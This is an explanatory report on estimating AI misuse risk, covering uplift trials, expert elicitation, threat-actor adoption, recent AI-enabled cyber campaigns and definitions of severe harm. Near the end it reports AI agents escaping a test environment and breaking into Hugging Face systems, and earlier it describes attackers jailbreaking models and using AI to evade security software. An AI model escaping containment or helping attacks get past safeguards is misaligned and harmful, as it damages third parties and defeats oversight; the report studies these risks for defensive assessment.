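In March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI tried to estimate that probability directly in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They selected five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 CTF tasks that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The times for these five ranged from 7 minutes to 5 hours 30 minutes. They then used *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from specialists. For each task, the specialists imagined that it was the hardest a model could solve, and estimated the chance that a criminal group using that model would succeed in developing and deploying malware against a large American company.

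This is one stage of a longer attack. The experts assumed that the group had completed the earlier stages and had access to the model's full abilities. They received a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters in another study had estimated for a group without a language model.

The researchers invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but only seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two people's answers because those two had misunderstood what was being asked. The two-hour workshop took place online, with the experts in two groups. For each task, they spent seven and a half minutes reading and making a first estimate, five minutes discussing it within their group, and two and a half minutes revising it. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement. The final estimates were as follows.

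| Fastest human time on the hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the estimates as 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that saturates Cybench. The experts behind the upper range disagreed sharply. On the hardest task, three experts in Group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and two in Group B both gave 38%. The average is 58%, which is not close to any of the five estimates. If the other stages of the attack stayed the same, Group B's figure would raise the expected number of successful attacks by about half, while the highest estimate, 75%, would triple it.

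The groups disagreed about what the benchmark measures. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that CTF tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas developing malware involves many connected problems. It added that few criminals know how to build effective software around a model. More precise Cybench scores would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues say that building more CTF tasks won't help either, and recommend tests that more closely resemble the stages of real attacks.

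Discussion also made the answers within each group more similar. One member of Group B changed their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. Another wrote after the discussion that they should give more weight to whether the task resembled a real network and less to its difficulty. The five answers on the hardest task are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five. Murray and colleagues report other weaknesses, including the short time for deliberation and the presentation of tasks in order of difficulty, which some participants felt encouraged them to raise each estimate. The scenario also did not specify how strong the company's defences were or how long the criminals had, and the experts asked about both. The participants included Lukošiūtė, Swanda and one of the paper's authors.

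The estimates also assume that attackers can get the model's help. If a model would give a group a 75% chance of success but only half of such groups could get past its safeguards, the average chance would be 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 25% = 50%. The mapping also stops at a task that took the fastest team five and a half hours. Claude Mythos Preview has since completed AISI's simulated attack, which is about 20 hours of work for a human. The two times are not directly comparable, but current models have probably passed the end of the scale. The workshop is more useful as a demonstration of the method, which SaferAI later applied to nine cyberattack scenarios, than as a source of numbers for today's models.

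### Testing people with and without AI

An uplift trial avoids much of this guesswork by testing people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, so that the groups differ only by chance in skill and motivation. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, that is evidence of AI's effect.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours each weekday on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless substitutes. Participants had an equipped laboratory but no protocols or technical help, and had to work out for themselves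 which materials to use.

The researchers gave 76 people internet access without AI, and another 77 internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as their main measure, or primary endpoint.

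Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Other results were more favourable to AI. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest difference was on a task that involved keeping cells alive, which 69% completed with AI and 55% without. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the combined evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by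 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, even though the raw ratio is 0.79. The direction changes because the raw estimate is based on only nine successes, and the model adjusts it using data from tasks that many people completed. This is a reasonable way to use sparse data, but it assumes that the tasks have something in common, and the researchers chose the analysis after the trial. The result is best read as weak evidence of a modest benefit.

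### What the null result rules out

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The trial provides strong evidence against an effect of that size for these novices and models, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

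The result also doesn't show what more skilled users could do with the same models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This suggests that participants might have gained more if they had been better trained to use the models, but those who used AI more heavily were not significantly more successful on the cell task. The models have since been replaced, and even GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended.

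Some features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and removed safeguards that ordinary users of commercial models would face. Participants never had to join the tasks into a complete project. Completing all three tasks therefore does not show that a person could have made a dangerous virus, with or without AI.

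Uplift in the laboratory also does not raise risk by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. The smaller increase in risk makes sense because an outbreak depends on more than novices' laboratory skill.

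### Trials of other tasks and models

AI has made a larger difference in trials of work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a study of eight sets of digital biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials of novices could miss the group that AI helps most.

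Developers have continued to run trials on newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, another developer's existing model, instead of with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and one outlier strongly affected the results. This does not support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. The models could have performed similarly because both help a great deal, and a trial with 20 people could easily miss a difference between them. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

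*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice for almost a year as they learned to use an AI hacking tool, and compared the novice's results with those of 29 people who had entered the same competition a year earlier without the tool. Such a case study can show how a beginner learns and where the tool fails, but it cannot separate the effect of the tool from the novice's talent or the months of practice.

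### A statistical rule for "material" uplift

These trials are hard to compare because researchers have used different participants, tasks and standards of evidence. Developers' safety frameworks also refer to "material" or "significant" uplift without always specifying how large it must be. In July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposed a fixed rule for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tested an unreleased model with 527 participants who had limited scientific training.

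Some participants wrote an attack plan with only the internet, while others had the model from the start. Comparing the two groups shows whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch. Another group wrote a plan with only the internet and revised it with the model on a second day, which shows whether the model helps people improve an existing plan. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI, on criteria including accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

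Uplift is material if at least one measure passes two tests, both for new plans and for revised ones:

- Statistical significance: the improvement must be significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by that number, so with 20 comparisons each would have to reach 0.25%. Without a correction, a study that makes 20 comparisons can expect one false alarm on average even if the model has no effect.
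- Practical significance: the improvement must be at least 10% of the measure's range. That means one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or ten percentage points for a probability.

The significance tests are Wilcoxon tests, which compare the ranks of the scores instead of their averages, so a few extreme scores have less influence.

Setting the rule in advance prevents a developer from choosing a convenient standard after seeing the data, and the second test prevents a trivial difference from counting just because the study was large. But ten percentage points is a very high threshold for rare events. If a model raised the estimated chance of a mass-casualty attack from 2% to 11%, the rule would not count the increase, even though the risk would be more than five times as high. It would count a rise from 50% to 60%. A rule that also considered the risk ratio would catch large relative increases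 in small risks.

Another weakness is that some of the improvement in revised plans may come from extra time rather than from the model. Participants who used the model on the second day had four more hours to work, and no group revised its plans without the model. Requiring an improvement in new plans as well makes a false alarm from the extra time less likely, but a model that greatly helped people write new plans and did nothing for revised ones would then pass as safe.

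Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological plans. The rule requires gains both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans, but they describe significant gains only in plans written from scratch, so it is unclear how the finding satisfies the rule. Amazon added safeguards and reports that the model then stayed below the threshold when the tests were repeated.

Two supplementary measures in the study illustrate saturation. The model passed the first if experts rated its instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in at least 10% of cases. It passed the second if at least 70% of the plans involved technical instruction from the model. It passed both in all four fields, including biology, where it provided no material uplift under the rule. The results on these measures therefore did not differ between the field in which the model improved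 people's plans and the fields in which it did not.

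## Estimating which threat actors will adopt a capability

Uplift adds to risk only if people who want to cause harm use the model. An analyst can split adoption into four quantities: how many potential actors exist, what share of them intend this kind of harm, what share of those would use AI for it, and how often each would try. Suppose 10,000 people use forums for trading stolen data. If 5% of them want to extort companies, 40% of those would use AI, and each would make six attempts a year, they would make 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 6 = 1,200 AI-assisted attempts a year.

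Not all of these attempts add to the baseline. If 150 of the 200 people using AI would each have made four attempts a year without it, 600 of the 1,200 attempts would have happened anyway, and AI has added only the other 600. An analyst who counted every AI-assisted attempt as extra would report twice the true increase.

It is easier to start with a population that AI does not directly change, such as members of a criminal market, and to record AI's effect in the later quantities. If the analyst instead starts with people who have the skill to break into a company, AI may enlarge that group by reducing the skill required.

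Errors in the four quantities multiply. If each estimate could be half or twice the true value, the true number of attempts in the example could be anywhere from 75 to 19,200, although the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine security experts to estimate the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage for one type of attack. The experts disagreed far more about the numbers of actors and attempts and the damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit. They also disagreed more when they considered more capable AI. Across nine types of attack, Murray and colleagues found that all the factors contributed to the estimated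 increase in risk and none was consistently the most important.

### Five levels of cyber operation

Analysts often group attackers by their resources. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND, Nevo and colleagues defined five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. They wanted to work out how well AI developers must protect their models against theft by different attackers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same definitions:

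| Level | People | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks by experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | Professional hackers, low-priority attacks by capable groups |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies |
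| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, with state support | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior employee, who have less money and skill than a criminal group but already have access to the organisation.

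The OC levels describe operations, not organisations. A leading state can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, and a capable criminal group may work at OC2 when it attacks at random. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how many operations take place at each level, not just count states and criminal groups.

If a model could find unknown software flaws as well as a good professional, it would mainly save time for an OC5 team, which already has better experts. A group of ten criminals at OC3 might gain an ability that they previously had to buy or do without. A hobbyist at OC1 could use the model to find a flaw but might lack the infrastructure to exploit it. If using the model for one operation cost $5,000, that would be five times the entire OC1 budget, half of the OC2 budget and 0.5% of the OC3 budget, so a fall in price would affect adoption most at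 the lowest levels. Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently favour weaker or stronger attackers across their nine scenarios.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) defines uplift as raising an actor to the equivalent of a higher tier. This covers a beginner who starts to perform like a professional, but not a state agency that remains at OC4 and carries out 300 operations a year instead of 100. The template also equates its lowest tier with OC1 but gives the attacker several weeks, while OC1 allows several days, so analysts who use the same scale can still have different attackers in mind.

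A single scale also assumes that money, staff, skill and infrastructure increase together, which Nevo and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes rating six attributes separately: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. AI makes separate ratings more useful, because one person with little money may now be able to do as much work as a team.

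### What each source of evidence misses

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. This is a share of the accounts that Anthropic caught, not of all attackers, and some kinds of misuse may be easier to catch than others. Suppose 1,000 people use a model to write malware and another 1,000 use it to research victims. If the developer catches 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, malware will account for 80% of the bans but only half of the misuse.

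Bans are also hard to compare over time. Anthropic used its findings to improve its detection, so the next set of banned accounts may look different even if attackers behave the same way. One person can also hold several accounts or use a stolen one.

Companies that respond to break-ins can find evidence that attackers used AI, whichever developer made it. Google's reports draw partly on the work of Mandiant, its incident response business. But Mandiant sees only victims who notice a break-in and ask for help, and a script written by a model may look like one written by a person. Responders are more likely to recognise AI when attackers are careless or automate heavily. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, Google says automated tools can produce recognisable network traffic and leave forensic evidence.

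The most skilled attackers are the least likely to appear in such records. Most advanced groups remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. An estimate based only on detected operations would therefore be too low for OC4 and OC5.

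Governments publish little of their intelligence on attackers. In its cyber strategy, the FBI writes that AI-enabled tools are shortening the time intrusions take and lowering the barriers for less sophisticated actors. This indicates the direction of the change, but analysts cannot use it to estimate the number of attackers.

Crime statistics include figures from before language models existed, so they are useful for estimating the baseline. However, they do not separate crimes by the tools used, so a flat total can hide widespread adoption, as the 2023 phishing figures illustrated. Many crimes also go unreported.

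Experts can combine these sources and allow for what is missing, but experts who have read the same threat reports may all repeat the same bias. Experts also know less about the most capable attackers. Those whom RAND consulted agreed much more about what is feasible at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5. When Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, the models' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but the models often predicted much less uplift for quantities such as the number of actors. Nobody knows the true values, so the difference doesn't show which group was wrong.

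It makes more sense to use each source for what it can support than to average them, which would not remove these biases. A developer's report can establish that some attackers use AI in a particular way, and crime statistics can show whether the total number of crimes is rising. Neither gives the share of attackers who use AI, so analysts still have to estimate it by judgement.

### Models that developers cannot monitor

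When people use a model through its developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, update the model's safeguards and close accounts. Developers lose these powers when they release an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* explains that users can copy such a model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot see them, and that the developer cannot recall it.

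The taxonomy cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the leading closed ones. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. An attacker who wants to avoid detection may therefore lose little capability by moving to an open-weight model. Reports of banned accounts give a lower limit on misuse, and the attackers missing from them may be the most careful ones.

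Some criminals still prefer commercial models. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, Google found in early 2026 that sellers were passing off jailbroken commercial models as custom-made hacking tools. There is also a large criminal market for stolen access to Anthropic's Claude. This market is only weak evidence that criminals find closed models more capable than free ones. Fewer would steal access if free models served them equally well, but stolen access also spares them the cost of computing power, which can be high for someone running a large model at home.

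### Misuse in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, attackers used AI mainly to save time. Google's *AI risk and resilience* describes state-sponsored groups that used its Gemini models to correct code, research software flaws and develop tools. They mostly failed to get past safeguards or gain new offensive abilities.

By that autumn, some attackers were giving AI a larger role. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had set up AI to carry out attacks autonomously. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs.

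Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that the way of working it had described in November 2025 had spread to every class of actor it investigated. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The cases include very different actors:

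| Actor | Reach | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Rebuilt the group's malware whenever security software detected it |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for unknown software flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective | Data from about 200 customers of one software company | Did nearly all the work in a theft of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
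| One French-speaking political activist | About 140,000 records from one victim, and at least four other websites breached | Helped develop a new exploit and managed other AI agents |

These cases are good evidence that several kinds of actor have adopted AI agents, but they do not show how common this is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical misuse.

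These campaigns are weaker evidence of uplift because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without AI. The French-speaking activist, for example, built a custom scanning tool and may already have been a skilled programmer. Anthropic argues that each campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, and that AI is turning low-level activists into advanced threats, and it may be right.

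Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The other cases therefore show what attackers did with weaker models, and attackers may achieve more when they get access to stronger ones.

Google's reports describe a similar change. In February 2026, according to ITPro, Google had not yet seen a "paradigm shift" among state-backed groups. By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving to "industrial-scale application" of AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding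 the exploit first.

In September, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) described a case Mandiant had investigated. An attacker using AI agents planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of login details in less than six hours. Google said at the time that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets.

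That had partly changed by November. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google had found attackers using a system that discovered and exploited software flaws without a person directing each step. Google had not seen attackers fully automate both stages before. But Coin Insider notes that Google still distinguishes this from an attack that is autonomous from beginning to end. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said most attackers were still exploiting known flaws, only much faster and on a larger scale.

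Google has a commercial interest in this account because it introduced an AI security product in response to the findings. This does not justify dismissing the findings, especially since Anthropic describes the same change, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind either company's reports.

### Whether the risk is still "moderate"

Lukošiūtė and Swanda called the risk from chat assistants "moderate" in early 2025, and these cases do not contradict that. They were assessing people who asked a chatbot for help with small tasks, and Google's account of that period is close to theirs. Most of the recent cases involve agents that carry out many steps of an attack, a different use that needs its own assessment.

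Several of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's judgements would change in that assessment. They judged that chat assistants did not significantly reduce costs and made work only slightly faster, but in the ShinyHunters case, agents did nearly all the work of stealing data from dozens of organisations. They also expected no change in attackers' ability to avoid detection, but the Russian group automated getting its malware past security software. Their judgement on novelty would change less, because most attackers still use known methods.

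Lukošiūtė and Swanda said that they would reconsider their "moderate" rating if a tool saved a ransomware gang a great deal of labour after a break-in. The ShinyHunters criminals committed a slightly different crime, stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, but they saved the same kind of labour. By that test, "moderate" is too low for agents. It is impossible to say by how much, because Lukošiūtė and Swanda never attached a number to the word and the new cases do not show how much total losses have risen.

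### Why past adoption is a poor guide

Past adoption trends are an unreliable guide to how quickly attackers will adopt AI, partly because attackers learn from each other. Within a year, an approach that Anthropic had first seen in a state-sponsored campaign had spread to criminals and lone activists. Anyone can now download free software that reproduces much of it. An analyst counting users in late 2025 would have had little warning of this spread, because setting up such a system was about to require much less expertise.

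Costs can also change abruptly. Help Net Security reports that Google considers the price of leading models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers. But list prices may be a poor measure of what attackers pay. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen access, and other criminals switched to their victims' AI accounts as soon as they had broken in. An estimate based on list prices would underestimate adoption by attackers who can steal access.

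Safeguards may move misuse elsewhere instead of stopping it. Help Net Security describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that used a tool for switching between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If one of them had banned the group, that company would have recorded less misuse while the group carried on with the other two. A fall in misuse at one developer therefore does not show that attackers have stopped using AI.

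Counts of threat actors who use AI can exaggerate the danger. A Chinese-linked group tried to build an automated attack system with Gemini, but Google disabled its accounts and saw no activity beyond these attempts. The group had adopted AI, but there is no sign that this attempt harmed anyone.

Knowing whether attackers use AI at all is also becoming less informative. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Hultquist says it is now safe to assume that they all do, at least "in some capacity". If he is right, the share of attackers who use AI is already close to 100%, but risk can still grow as they hand more of the work to AI. The 40% in the calculation at the start of this discussion should then be the share who use AI in a specific way, such as letting agents run most of an attack. It also helps to estimate that share under stated conditions, for example if an open-weight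 model matched today's best closed models, instead of extending a past trend.

### Harm without a threat actor

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their testing environment and accessed parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Khaama Press reports that they used exposed login details and software flaws. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations and says it has strengthened its security.

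No malicious user set out to attack Hugging Face in the July incident. By contrast, the automated attacks that Google reported in November ran without a person directing each step, but criminals had set them up for their own purposes. An estimate of human adoption covers those attacks because it counts the criminals. It gives zero for the July incident because nobody intended the harm. Multiplying adoption by capability and damage then gives zero risk, however large the other two are, and better data on criminals would not correct this.

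Analysts can instead add a separate risk scenario for tests of hacking ability, which can cause harm as well as provide evidence of capability. They would estimate how many times developers run capable agents, how often an agent gets out of its test environment and into someone else's systems, and how much damage it does there. If developers ran 100,000 such tests a year and one in 50,000 led to a break-in, they could expect two break-ins a year. These figures are invented, but they show that the number of incidents would depend on how much testing developers do and how well they contain it.

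Some security specialists already treat this as a separate problem. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which work on AI security mattered most. Studying how advanced AI systems might attack the infrastructure that runs them ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could increase demand for the company's services. The ranking therefore calls for some caution, but the July incident is independent evidence that the problem is real.

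## Estimating the harm if misuse succeeds

After estimating how many attacks will succeed, an assessor still has to estimate the damage each one does. This estimate depends partly on evidence and partly on choices about which harms to count.

### Unit, period and baseline

Assessors can measure harm in deaths, money or disruption. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI review of 12 developers' policies, suggests using economic damage for cyber risks and deaths for chemical and biological ones. Each unit leaves something out. If ransomware closes three hospitals for two weeks, economic damage includes the repairs and lost revenue, and the death count includes patients who were treated too late, if anyone can identify them. Neither includes the pain of patients who spent those weeks waiting for an operation. *Intolerable Risk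 Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may accept different risks depending on whether the assessor counts lives lost or quality of life. An assessor can report several units side by side, but adding them together requires putting a price on a life, which is a value judgement.

A 1% limit on the probability of harm means little without a stated time period, because a 1% chance each year is almost a 10% chance over a decade.

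An assessor who counts harm per event can miss harm that builds up across many smaller events. A thousand ransomware attacks in a year, costing $5 million each, do $5 billion of damage, yet none comes near a limit of $1 billion per event. It may also be unclear what counts as one event. If malicious code spreads through a single supplier to 10,000 companies and costs each $200,000, an assessor could record one $2 billion event or 10,000 small ones.

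The last choice is whether to estimate total harm or only the harm AI adds. Suppose criminals without AI would carry out ten successful attacks a year, each causing $10 million in damage, and with AI they carry out 14 at $12 million each. The total is $168 million, of which AI adds $68 million. Counting only the four extra attacks would give $48 million and miss the extra $2 million in each of the other ten. A government planning its emergency services needs the total, while a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the model adds.

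OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk most closely only if, among other criteria, the outcome is "net new", meaning that it would not be possible at that scale, by that actor or for that cost without frontier AI. The framework gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline. A fixed date prevents the baseline from rising with every new model.

### When one catastrophe dominates the average

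Rare catastrophes can make up nearly all of the average damage. Here is an invented set of 1,000 successful attacks:

| Damage per attack | Number of attacks | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 900 | $90 million |
| $5 million | 99 | $495 million |
| $10 billion | 1 | $10 billion |

The average cost across the 1,000 attacks is about $10.6 million, although 900 of them cost $100,000 each. The single catastrophe accounts for 94% of the total. Doubling the cost of those 900 attacks would raise the average by less than 1%, while a second catastrophe of the same size would almost double it.

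Past records are a poor guide in such a case. An analyst with a random sample of 200 attacks of this kind would have an 82% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and would then estimate the average harm at roughly $590,000, about one-eighteenth of the true figure. The analyst therefore has to rely on judgement to estimate the worst case, which has the largest effect on the average. If experts thought the worst case was $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the average would rise to about $100 million, even though the observed data had not changed. A report is more informative if it gives the average with and without the worst case, along with the probability assigned to that case.

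### What counts as severe harm

Another approach is to set a threshold of harm and estimate how likely an attack is to exceed it. OpenAI calls a harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Its earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, used the same dollar amount but gave the human toll only as "many individuals".

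OpenAI sets a much lower threshold in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The risks this framework covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

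*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how AI might contribute to a terrorist attack. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper says the study counts a terrorist attack as a major event if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. He says certain frontier AI laws use some of the same thresholds. OpenAI's wording of the legal standard does not mention serious injuries, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would meet only the study's definition.

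The table compares these lines with one that Stelling and colleagues quote from the developer xAI. The last column shows the money divided by the number of people, taking "thousands" as 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion.

| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | $100 million |
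| OpenAI's wording for legal compliance | More than 50 dead | $1 billion of property damage or losses | $20 million |
| Belfer Center's major terrorism event | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of damage | $20 million |
| xAI's limit for misuse | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion of damage | $10 million |

Probably nobody intended these figures as prices for a life, but they show that a definition's casualty and financial thresholds can differ in strictness. OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" is at least 40 times as high as the Belfer Center's for casualties and 200 times as high for financial damage.

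An attack that killed 300 people and did $5 billion of damage would meet every threshold in the table except OpenAI's "severe harm". Forecasts that use different thresholds can therefore seem to contradict each other when they don't. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Casper says there are credible risks of a major event within months or a year or two, if not now. Someone could agree with him and still think severe harm in OpenAI's sense is very unlikely.

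The same financial loss also does more harm to a smaller economy. A loss of $1 billion is less than 0.1% of annual output for Australia, which produces about $1.75 trillion a year, but 20% for a country that produces $5 billion. Raman and colleagues make the same point about infrastructure, where damage that a rich country could absorb may be catastrophic elsewhere.

None of these definitions sets a limit on risk, because none gives an acceptable probability. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer in their review expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and that Google DeepMind referred to "severe harm" without defining it. OpenAI's definition may also change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

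### How defences and recovery change the damage

The same attack can do very different amounts of damage depending on how quickly its victims recover. A company that loses $20 million for each day its computers are down loses $200 million in ten days, but only $60 million if it can restore its systems from backups in three. Delay does more harm in an epidemic because the damage compounds. If infections double every week, a health service that responds two weeks late faces an outbreak four times as large.

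Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure how well a country could withstand AI-related attacks. They divide the evidence into three parts:

- Vulnerability: background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm.
- Coping capacity: the resources and systems that help it absorb a shock, respond and recover in the immediate aftermath.
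- Adaptive capacity: policies and other measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm over the medium to long term.

"Vulnerability" has a broader meaning here than in RAND's formula, where it is the probability that an attack does damage. Gandhi and colleagues approximate each part with indicators, which are facts that an assessor can look up or ask officials and experts about. Their prototype includes the following:

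| Part | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Hospital beds per person; population health and density; presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install software fixes | Emergency services; stockpiles of medical countermeasures; specialist training |
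| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term preparedness plans |

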